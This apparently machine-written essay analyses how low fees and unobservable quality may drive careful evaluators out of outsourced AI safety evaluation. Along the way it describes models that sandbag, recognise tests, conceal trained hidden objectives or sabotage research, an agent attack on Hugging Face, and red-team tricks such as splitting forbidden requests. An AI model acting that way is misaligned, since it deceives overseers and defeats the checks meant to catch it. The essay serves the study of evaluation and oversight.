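# Fees and the quality of outsourced AI safety evaluation: adverse selection, single buyers and the exit of good evaluators

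## Outside evaluation of AI systems and the argument about low fees

Outside evaluation of AI is the testing of AI systems, and of the companies that build them (developers), by people who do not work for those companies. Developers and governments want to know what a new model can do, how it behaves and whether the precautions around it work. An evaluator is any outside person or organisation, from a single contractor to a research non-profit, that a developer or government pays or asks to find out. In accounting and environmental inspection, the usual word is "auditor".

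Demand for outside evaluation of AI systems rose sharply in 2026. In September, after a run of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document with a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge is voluntary. More evaluation will not help much if it is poor, and low fees might make it poor. A buyer who cannot tell careful work from careless work, and who pays little for either, may lose the careful evaluators first.

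### What an evaluator does for the money

The simplest outside evaluation is a capability test. The evaluator gives the model tasks from a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, scores the answers and compares the score with a threshold. If the model does well, the developer may train it to refuse such requests from the public, or may delay the release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its 2026 release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days. NPR reported SecureBio's disclosure that it got four and had narrowed the scope of the assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

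Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, is to run one at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, published in November 2026, Apollo will get access to selected models (some of them unreleased), training data and records of flagged behaviour. It will use these to judge whether the models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did. A weakness of such tests is that some models now recognise them and may behave better while being tested.

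Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find how it can fail or misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this adversarial testing and describes it as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious person might use. A red-teamer might reword a forbidden request fifty times, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. In September 2026, Anthropic said it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and the plan includes adversarial testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

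An audit of safety practices looks past the model to the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, on the basis of deep access to information that is not public. Their leading example is from 2025. Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR, a non-profit, reviewed it: the method, the test results, the information on deployment and the descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which they also call the peak of current practice. (Three of the co-authors work at METR, so this is not quite a stranger's verdict.)

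A developer may want outside evaluators to rerun its own tests and confirm the numbers, to investigate the question with their own method, or to provide extra specialist help in a busy month. The purpose matters for quality because a rerun can be checked against an earlier answer, while an open-ended search for unknown failures has no such answer to compare with.

### Who sells, who buys, and what counts as a fee

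Outside evaluation has few sellers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on the most advanced AI. At the time of their count, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The sellers also include companies, such as Accenture and the smaller security firms Gray Swan and Haize Labs, and individual red-teamers who work on contract.

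Developers are the main buyers. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations for good tests of dangerous capabilities and said that demand exceeded supply, according to the French trade press article *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. Governments can buy evaluations from outside testers and also supply them through institutes that test models with their own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

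"Fee" here covers more than money, because some of the best-known evaluators take no money from the companies they examine. In a report quoted by NPR, METR disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products. It says that it otherwise takes no payment from them. The non-profit Transluce also declines payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Developers give such evaluators access, computing power, time and the freedom to publish, and can be stingy with all of these. Allowing four days where the standard suggests twenty, for example, affects the work as a low fee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*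 (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes" in OpenAI's new programme.

### The terms of the argument

Two hypothetical firms, Ash and Birch, offer to test the same model. Ash is thorough and will not take the job for less than $200,000. Birch is quick and will take it for $80,000.

The *detection rate* is the probability that an evaluator finds and reports a serious flaw when there is one. If Ash's rate is 0.9 and Birch's is 0.4, then out of ten models with one serious flaw each, Ash will on average report nine of the flaws and Birch four. The definition includes reporting because an evaluator who sees a flaw and keeps quiet is worth no more to the public than one who misses it. An evaluation that reports no serious flaw is a *clean report*, and a clean report from Birch can look just like one from Ash.

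A *reservation fee* is the lowest fee at which an evaluator will take the work. Ash's is $200,000, perhaps because a bank would pay Ash's people that much for the five weeks the job takes.

*Adverse selection* is a worsening of the mix of sellers that happens when the buyer cannot tell good sellers from poor ones and pays both the same. A buyer who offers $120,000 to every seller will get Birch and never Ash. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to the market among AI developers, where careful developers bear the cost of safety while careless ones make similar claims for less. They propose audits as a remedy. The argument about low fees amounts to a worry that the market for audits can suffer from adverse selection too.

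*Moral hazard* is a seller's hidden choice to do less than the buyer paid for. For example, Birch bills for ten days of testing but does only six. This happens after the seller has taken the job, so it is different from adverse selection, which concerns who takes the job.

A *monopsony* is a market with one buyer, or with one buyer large enough to influence the price it pays. If one public agency buys every audit of a country's town councils, an audit firm that dislikes the agency's price cannot sell a council audit to anyone else.

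*Quality exit* is the departure of evaluators with high detection rates before those with low ones. Ash leaves testing to work for the bank, and Birch stays. Ash's alternative is *cutting corners*, which means staying in the market but doing less careful work for the fee. Ash would accept the $120,000 and drop half its tests, and its detection rate would fall to 0.6. If Ash hid the cut, this would be moral hazard. SecureBio's narrower assessment of Astra was not moral hazard, because SecureBio disclosed the narrower scope.

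### Six premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. The buyer cannot see the quality of an evaluation, either before it pays or afterwards.
2. Good evaluators have higher reservation fees than poor ones.
3. One buyer sets the fee.
4. That buyer sets the fee below what good evaluators need.
5. Good evaluators who cannot get their reservation fee leave the market. They do not stay and cut corners.
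6. No rule of purchase and no other source of money prevents this.

Therefore the evaluators who remain are the poorer ones.

An evaluator with detection rate *d* and reservation fee *r*(*d*) stays when *r*(*d*) ≤ *F*, where *F* is the fee on offer. If *r* rises with *d*, every evaluator with a detection rate above the cutoff *d\**, where *r*(*d\**) = *F*, leaves. The fee therefore unintentionally limits quality. In the invented case, a buyer who used Ash and Birch in turn would have had an average detection rate of 0.65 and would have missed 35 serious flaws in every 100. At a fee of $120,000, only Birch stays, and the buyer misses 60 in every 100.

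In the argument about low fees, nobody acts in bad faith. The buyer would prefer Ash to Birch but cannot tell which is which. This differs from a more familiar complaint about auditors, that the client pays for a favourable opinion and gets one. A developer who wanted a clean report at any price might deliberately seek out Birch and pay it well.

Theory can show that the conclusion follows from the six premises. It can also partly support premise 4, the low fee, because a buyer that wants to spend as little as possible, faces no rival and sees no difference in the product has good reason to push the fee down. But deriving the low fee also requires assuming that the buyer either fails to foresee who will leave or does not mind enough to raise the fee. A buyer that knew about Ash and Birch, and cared about the missing 25 flaws, might offer everyone $200,000 and accept overpaying Birch. Whether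 real buyers do so is an empirical question.

The other five premises are empirical, and each could turn out to be false in AI. The premise that buyers cannot see quality has the strongest support. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities are lacking and that results are therefore hard to compare. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise and independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the developer. A buyer can check expertise and independence from a CV and a list of shareholdings, but these don't show the evaluator's detection rate.

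Good evaluators plausibly cost more, since careful work takes longer and the people who can do it have other offers. Brundage and colleagues note that government agencies in technical fields often cannot match private salaries and lose their specialists. But someone who tests AI models because they fear what the models might do may accept a low wage and still be among the best. If enough good evaluators are like that, a low fee drives out mediocre evaluators and keeps the devoted ones, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

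AI developers are single buyers only to a degree, since several of them buy evaluations but each alone decides who sees its unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators are left to decide which terms they can accept with dignity. He was talking about terms in general and gave no figures for fees, so his remark suggests that developers can set low fees but doesn't show whether they have. Adverse selection can also occur with many buyers, but when there is only one, Ash has no one else to sell to.

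The premise about whether evaluators leave or cut corners is the least certain of the six. Economic theory allows either, and it matters to the public which one happens. If Ash has cut corners, a better fee and closer supervision may restore its work within a year, but if it has disbanded its team, there may be nobody left to hire. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Premise 6 rules out outside support such as philanthropy, so this funding weakens the argument as applied to METR or Transluce, though it does little for a red-teamer on contract.

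### Why the evidence comes from other audits

Testing these premises requires records of fees, of which evaluators left the market and of how good their work was. Almost no such records exist for AI evaluation, because contracts are confidential and negotiated individually, and the field is only a few years old. It also has only a few dozen organisations, which would be a small sample even if all of them shared their financial records.

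Older audit markets have evidence on fees and quality that AI evaluation lacks. Accounting has decades of published fees, and inspectors check the auditors' files. In environmental audit, a researcher can re-measure a factory chimney's emissions and compare the reading with the auditor's, which is about as close as anyone gets to observing a detection rate. Public audit includes the rarer case of a single purchaser that sets fees for hundreds of similar bodies.

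In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine audit regimes, including aircraft certification and medical software, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They found that public bodies were more involved where information is sensitive, checking is costly, risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They did not measure how well any of the regimes worked, so their study is a precedent for drawing on other fields but not evidence about fees.

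The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect, and it probably understates the harm from low fees in one respect and overstates it in another. A financial auditor checks accounts against a written standard, while a red-teamer looks for failures that nobody has described yet, so quality should be even harder to judge in AI evaluation than in accounting. But fear of what AI might do, a kind of motive few accountants have, could keep some good evaluators working for fees that would make an audit firm's staff leave.

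## Why a buyer cannot easily tell a good evaluation from a poor one

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a coat before paying for it, so a coat is a search good. A restaurant meal is an experience good, because the diner has to eat it to judge it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

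How well a developer can judge an AI evaluation it has bought depends on what the evaluation finds. If the evaluator reports a flaw, it can hand over the prompts and the model's answers, and the developer can check the result by running the prompts again. If the report is clean, the developer can only rerun tests that found nothing. If a serious flaw later surfaces in public use, the developer learns that the evaluator missed it, perhaps a year too late. If none surfaces, the system may have been sound, or nobody may have triggered the flaw yet. So evaluation is a credence good, one whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying it, mainly when the report is clean, which is also when a developer is most likely to release the model.

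Garage customers have two partial remedies. They can ask for the old part back, which proves that the mechanic replaced it, or they can refuse to pay unless the car runs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, call the first condition verifiability and the second liability. They show that a market can keep experts honest if either condition holds, given some further assumptions about the customers and the service.

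Neither remedy works well for evaluation. A developer can count the tests in an evaluator's log, but the count doesn't show whether a better attacker would have chosen different ones. To hold an evaluator liable for a missed flaw, someone would have to prove that competent testing would have found it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also leave hidden differences in ability and effort out of their model because these are not peculiar to credence goods, but such differences are most of the problem in evaluation. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find that no equilibrium is free of fraud if customers cannot assess a service before or after buying it. However, the sellers in their model cheat on purpose, while a poor evaluator may be honest and doing its best.

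### Finding a flaw and reporting it

The detection rate is close to a standard definition in accounting. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. For a system that does have a flaw, it splits the detection rate *d* into two factors:

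*d* = P(finds the flaw) × P(reports the flaw, having found it)

An evaluator's detection rate depends on its competence in finding flaws and its independence in reporting them. An evaluator with a detection rate of 30% might find three flaws in ten and report them all, or find nine in ten and report only a third of those. Time, tools and better staff would help the first evaluator but not the second, which needs a client it can displease without serious harm to its business.

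DeAngelo's full wording refers to the market's estimate of the probability, whereas the detection rate is the actual probability. If the two always matched, premise 1 would be false and buyers could simply pay for reputation.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose two firms each test 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 (20%) have a serious flaw. Ash, the thorough firm, detects 90% of these flaws. Cedar, a hypothetical firm even weaker than Birch, detects 30%. Neither reports a flaw that isn't there.

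| | Ash | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 180 | 60 |
| Flaws missed | 20 | 140 |
| Clean reports | 820 (82%) | 940 (94%) |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 20/820 = 2.4% | 140/940 = 14.9% |

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the last row directly. If *p* is the share of systems with a flaw, then

P(flaw | clean report) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

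For Ash this is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, and for Cedar it is 0.14/0.94, or about 14.9%. A clean report from Cedar leaves about six times as much risk as one from Ash. It is not much better than no report, since the risk was 20% before testing.

The buyer doesn't see the last row. It sees only that Ash's reports are clean 82% of the time and Cedar's 94%, a difference that is hard to notice over a handful of jobs. If a buyer thinks a new firm is equally likely to be as good as Ash or as bad as Cedar, one clean report raises the probability that the firm is like Cedar from 50% to 53% (0.94 / (0.94 + 0.82)). Five clean reports in a row raise it only to 66%.

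A correctly reported flaw is better evidence because it is three times as likely to come from Ash, but most systems have no flaw to report. If each firm tests ten systems, there is nearly one chance in three that Ash reports no more flaws than Cedar. The buyer would need about 115 evaluations from each firm to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level.

Real buyers are worse off than this one. They don't know what share of systems have flaws (20% in this example), so they can't tell whether a firm with a long run of clean reports was careless or had well-behaved models to test. Evaluators also raise false alarms. If Cedar wrongly reported a flaw in 15% of sound systems, it would report flaws in 18% of all systems, as often as Ash. A buyer who only counted reported flaws would see no difference between the two firms, and would have to check each reported flaw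 to tell them apart.

### Why AI systems make this harder

A model's test score, unlike a company's ledger, depends on the skill of the person examining it. Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to get the model to show what it can do, produces low scores, which look like good news on a test of dangerous abilities. The problem is worse if the model is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose or because it was trained to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that did this and found that changing the prompts did not reliably recover the hidden ability. Training the models on a single correct answer recovered it every time, but an evaluator can do this only if the developer allows it to train the model. Training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

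Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with model size, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A less careful evaluator could have run the same tests and issued a clean report. How much this recognition matters is in dispute. The same paper cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on their behaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, is more pessimistic, writing in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

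Even with the same model and the same questions, results depend on how the evaluator scores them. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined a rule that judged whether a model had recovered from a fault in its work by checking whether it visibly redid the step. The rule could not represent cases in which the model quietly replaced the faulty result, which made up 10% to 85% of the fault events that the researchers could classify. Identical reruns at a setting meant to remove randomness also changed whether one model's answer was correct on 8% of the questions.

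Specialists don't agree on what good work looks like either. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Several researchers who design such tests replied that the criticisms applied to only some of the papers, which the institute had also said. If experts disagree about published work, a purchasing manager has little chance of judging the quality of a confidential report.

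Confidentiality hides quality from everyone except the developer and the evaluator. Buck, a Redwood researcher who writes on LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he says he doesn't mean as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on unstated facts. He applies it to METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report because the review drew on company secrets. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released that review with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and an internal review, so outsiders can compare the three documents but cannot check the private facts behind them. Premise 1 therefore applies more strongly to governments and members of the public who rely on an evaluation than to the developer that commissioned it.

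### Checks a buyer could add

None of this makes quality unmeasurable. A buyer that is willing to pay for it can check the work.

One way to check an evaluation is to have someone else evaluate the same system. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. Repeating an evaluation works best when there is a fixed quantity to measure again, as in the back-checks of factory pollution in Gujarat. In AI evaluation, a second evaluator who uses the same methods may well miss the same flaws, in which case a second report that finds no problems adds little evidence to the first.

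Inspecting the evaluator's files is another check, but accounting shows that the results are hard to interpret. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, recently found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, a rate its chair called unacceptable. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) reply in *The State of Audit Quality* that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate and that failures cost investors very little.

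If only 2% of systems had a serious flaw, an evaluator such as Cedar, which misses seven flaws in ten, would still be correct in 98.6% of its clean reports. Those reports may be accurate because the clients are mostly honest, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often an evaluator detects flaws. Inspection results do seem to inform buyers. In a Bocconi University thesis, Erinc finds that companies prefer auditors who do better in PCAOB inspections, which is evidence against a strong form of premise 1, at least in accounting. But inspectors need to know what counts as sufficient work, and AI evaluation has few agreed standards.

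Accreditation, in which some body certifies evaluators before they sell anything, is limited by the same shortage of standards. It can exclude the worst evaluators, but it doesn't help a buyer choose among those that pass. A certificate also helps only if buyers understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) finds that a market can settle on low quality even when truthful certification is available, because too few customers can interpret it. The paper is a theoretical preprint about AI products, but its reasoning also applies to evaluations.

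### Planted flaws

The most direct check is to plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. Because every such test contains a flaw, a buyer can learn a lot from a few of them. With ten planted flaws each, Ash would find more than Cedar over 99% of the time, compared with 68% of the time in ten ordinary evaluations each. A buyer willing to run such tests could learn much more about an evaluator's quality than premise 1 allows.

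In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have the secret objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, for example that they give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training then taught it to hide these beliefs. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

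Three out of four is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams can't repeat the challenge to narrow that range, because they now know the answer. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same challenge in July 2025 to an AI agent, which could start afresh any number of times. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. They had also used the challenge to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

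*AuditBench* extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. How the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model mattered as much as the tools did, with average success across the tools ranging from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

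Humans have had mixed results in later games. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, a team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on five models and classified only one correctly. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it got two right, still worse than chance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result at Anthropic. A researcher with help from an automated auditor correctly sorted three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and the automated auditor on its own found only one of the three.

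*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) has the design closest to a paid job. Human auditors examined records of AI-run research projects, knowing that each had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. They had 90 minutes per project, unlimited computing power and their choice of AI assistants, but they still struggled to detect the sabotage. They also had to write down their suspicions after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. A buyer deciding on a fee could use the same method to measure how much an extra half-hour of an evaluator's time improves the result.

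The most basic limit of planted flaws as a measure of quality is that somebody has to think of the flaw first. A red-teamer's most valuable finding may be a failure that nobody would have thought to plant. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the flaws they planted are easier to find, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model, while Taylor and colleagues think that theirs may be harder to find than flaws that arise by accident.

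An evaluator's detection rate also varies with the kind of flaw. In *AuditBench*, the agent using ordinary chat found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When the agent also had transcripts from an automated testing tool called Petri, it found the first flaw in 37 runs and the second in 41. Whoever chooses the planted flaws can therefore decide which evaluator looks better.

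Finally, these games test evaluators' competence but barely test their independence. A team wins by reporting a planted flaw, but an evaluator that reports a real one a week before a release risks losing the client. A perfect score on planted flaws doesn't predict what an evaluator will do in that situation.

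## Adverse selection when every evaluator is paid the same fee

A buyer that can't tell good evaluators from poor ones has no reason to pay the good ones more. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what a single price can do to a market where only sellers know the quality of what they sell. His main example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang.

The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of bad cars are happy to sell at that price, but owners of good cars may decide to keep theirs. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars drop out too. Akerlof showed that this can continue until there is no market left.

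In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. If everyone could see quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold. If buyers can't see quality, then at any price *p* up to 2, only the owners of cars with quality *p* or less will sell, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. The average car on sale is therefore worth 3/2 × *p*/2 to a buyer, which is three-quarters of the price. Above 2, buyers would lose an even larger share of their money, so nobody buys at any price. Akerlof put the loss from these missed sales at half a unit per car.

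Adverse selection can come from a high price as well as a low one. Health insurance customers know more about their health than the insurer does, and a high price drives away the healthy ones. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 found it so hard to get cover. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Evaluators, like owners of used cars, are sellers who know more than the buyer about what they are selling, so in their market a low fee drives away the good ones.

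### From cars to evaluators

In Akerlof's market, the owner of a good car turns down a low price because the car is worth keeping, so the best cars have the highest reservation prices by definition. An evaluator has no such asset to keep, and turns down a low fee because its people could earn more doing something else. The best evaluators therefore have the highest reservation prices only if the ability to find flaws also earns good money elsewhere, which is premise 2 and needs evidence.

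An evaluator can also respond to a lower fee by doing less work, whereas a car's quality doesn't change with its price. For the moment, suppose each evaluator's detection rate is fixed and it can only accept the fee or leave the market.

Suppose also that detection rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that an evaluator's reservation fee is its detection rate times $100,000:

*r*(*d*) = $100,000 × *d*

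An evaluator that finds and reports nine serious flaws in ten needs $90,000, and one that catches two in ten needs $20,000. (Both are cheaper than Ash and Birch, but the round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The buyer offers everyone the same fee *F* and picks at random from those who accept. Every evaluator with a detection rate of *F*/$100,000 or less accepts, and because the rates are evenly spread, the average is half of that:

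average detection rate = *F* / $200,000, for fees up to $100,000

The last two columns of the table show what an average evaluation is worth to two buyers. One would pay up to $150,000 for an evaluation with a detection rate of 1 and the other up to $300,000, and both value lower rates in proportion.

| Fee | Evaluators willing | Best detection rate left | Average detection rate | Value to the $150,000 buyer | Value to the $300,000 buyer |
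|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| $80,000 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.40 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| $60,000 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.30 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| $40,000 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.20 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $20,000 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.10 | $15,000 | $30,000 |

Cutting the fee from $80,000 to $40,000 lowers the average detection rate from 0.40 to 0.20. If the buyer has 100 systems tested, each with one serious flaw, it will miss 80 flaws instead of 60. If it cuts the fee in small steps, evaluators leave in order from most to least able, starting with those whose detection rates are just under 0.8. Raising the fee above $100,000 does not improve detection, because every evaluator is already willing to work for $100,000.

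No fee is worth paying for the $150,000 buyer. Whatever it offers, the evaluation it gets is worth three-quarters of the fee, exactly as with Akerlof's cars. For the $300,000 buyer, the evaluation is worth one and a half times the fee, so every fee in the table leaves it better off. The dividing line is $200,000. (Which of these fees a single buyer would choose is a separate question.)

The outcome for the $150,000 buyer is wasteful, because every evaluator's work is worth 50% more to the buyer than the evaluator's reservation fee. A buyer that could see detection rates and pay each evaluator its reservation fee would gain $25,000 on an average job.

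Suppose this buyer starts with a fee of $100,000 and finds that the work is worth only $75,000 on average. It cuts the fee to $75,000. Everyone with a detection rate above 0.75 leaves, the average detection rate falls to 0.375, and the work is now worth $56,250. The buyer cuts the fee to that amount, and more evaluators leave. After ten cuts, the fee is below $6,000, and the best remaining evaluator catches fewer than six flaws in a hundred.

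AI developers are probably more like the $300,000 buyer, because a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could cost a developer far more than any evaluation, at least if the flaw came to light. If so, low fees are unlikely to destroy the market for AI evaluation. The more realistic danger is that developers keep buying evaluations, and find them worth the money, when only the weaker half of potential evaluators is doing the work.

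### What the result depends on

The collapse of the market is a more fragile result than the fall in quality, because it requires evaluators of every standard, down to the completely useless. If the worst evaluator instead has a detection rate of 0.4, the average detection rate at a fee of $100,000 is 0.7. That is worth $105,000 even to the $150,000 buyer, so the market survives. But cutting the fee from $80,000 to $40,000 still lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4.

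Both results depend on the buyer being unable to observe quality, so even a crude test would help. If the $150,000 buyer could tell only whether an evaluator's detection rate was above or below 0.5, it could offer $100,000 to the better half. Their average detection rate is 0.75, which is worth $112,500 to this buyer, so it would make an average of $12,500 per job, where before it could only lose money. A buyer could learn at least that much by testing evaluators on the planted flaws in *AuditBench* and similar studies.

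Both results also depend on every evaluator being offered the same fee. In practice, AI developers negotiate with evaluators one at a time, so fees can differ. But a poor evaluator can ask for $90,000 as easily as a good one. Unless the buyer can check an evaluator's quality, a high quotation is no evidence of it, and differences in fees will reflect bargaining skill.

The last condition is that better evaluators need higher fees. If every evaluator needed $40,000, a cut from $80,000 to $40,000 would drive nobody away, and a cut to $39,000 would drive everybody away. Neither cut would change the mix of good and poor evaluators. If better evaluators needed less money than poor ones, a cut would improve the mix.

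Premise 2 requires only that better evaluators tend to have higher reservation fees. Suppose the exact link between quality and reservation fee holds for only half of the evaluators, and the reservation fees of the other half are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 regardless of ability. Cutting the fee from $80,000 to $40,000 then lowers the average detection rate from 0.45 to 0.35, which is half the fall that occurs when the link holds for everyone, and some of the very best evaluators stay. The weaker the tendency, the less a low fee reduces the average detection rate.

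### What a careful evaluation costs

Staff are probably the largest cost of a careful evaluation. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is about $2,000 a day over 250 working days. At that rate, one person would cost $40,000 for the 20 business days suggested in AEF-1 and $8,000 for the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. Four people working for five weeks at the same rate would cost $200,000, which is what the imaginary firm Ash charges.

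Longer assignments cost much more. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says Apollo's assessment at OpenAI took six people four months. That is two years of one person's time, or about $1 million at METR's top salary. Apollo may well pay less, but the figure excludes computing, offices and management.

Thorough evaluators also tend to need more time than they planned. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI platform, it planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited it back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A less careful investigator could have written its report after the first two days. On a fixed fee, an evaluator that went back would earn less per day, so it would need a higher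 fee to take such a job again.

People who can do this work can also work elsewhere. For example, Beth Barnes, a leading evaluator, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies that evaluators examine, before she founded METR in 2022. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations without all four should subcontract or form consortia. This would presumably make a good audit even more expensive, since several organisations would need to be paid.

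Barnes said that METR, which had about 35 employees, was struggling to find enough researchers even though it had raised plenty of money. Premise 2 requires skilled people to be expensive, and a shortage that persists at pay of half a million dollars a year suggests that they are. It also suggests that a buyer who raised its fee wouldn't immediately find more good evaluators, because some of the people it wanted would first have to learn the work.

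Computing can cost as much as staff. METR (2026) reported that an attacker stole the key to its account with a model developer and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, more than METR's highest advertised annual salary. The attacker wasn't running an evaluation, so the sum doesn't indicate what one normally costs, but it shows how quickly model use can become expensive. More computing can also find more flaws, as it did when Anthropic pooled the findings of many auditing agents.

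However, the developer had given METR the credits for free before they were stolen. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. When the developer pays for computing, a thorough evaluator doesn't need a higher fee to cover it. Computing costs matter more for a small firm or a contractor that doesn't get free credits.

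The model's straight-line relation between quality and fee is probably too simple, because the last few flaws are usually the hardest to find. Suppose each day of testing reveals a tenth of the remaining flaws. Four days would find 34% of them and twenty days 88%, so five times the work finds about two and a half times as many flaws. If reservation fees rose in a similar way, for example with the square of the detection rate, a cut from $80,000 to $40,000 would lower the average detection rate by 29%, from 0.45 to 0.32, compared with 50% on the straight line. The $150,000 buyer could also buy evaluations without loss at any fee up to about $56,000. Good evaluators would still leave first, but a modest cut would do less harm.

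### When low pay attracts devoted people

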